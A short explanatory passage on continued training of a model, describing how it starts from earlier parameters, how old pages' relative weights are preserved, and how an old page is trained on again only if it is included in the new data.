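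Continued training starts from the parameters that the first run produced and adds new updates to them. The extra steps shrink the update weight of every old page by the same factor, so a page that had twice the weight of another still does. An old page gets a new position in the training order only if the developers include it in the new data. The model then trains on it a second time, starting with whatever it retained from the first.
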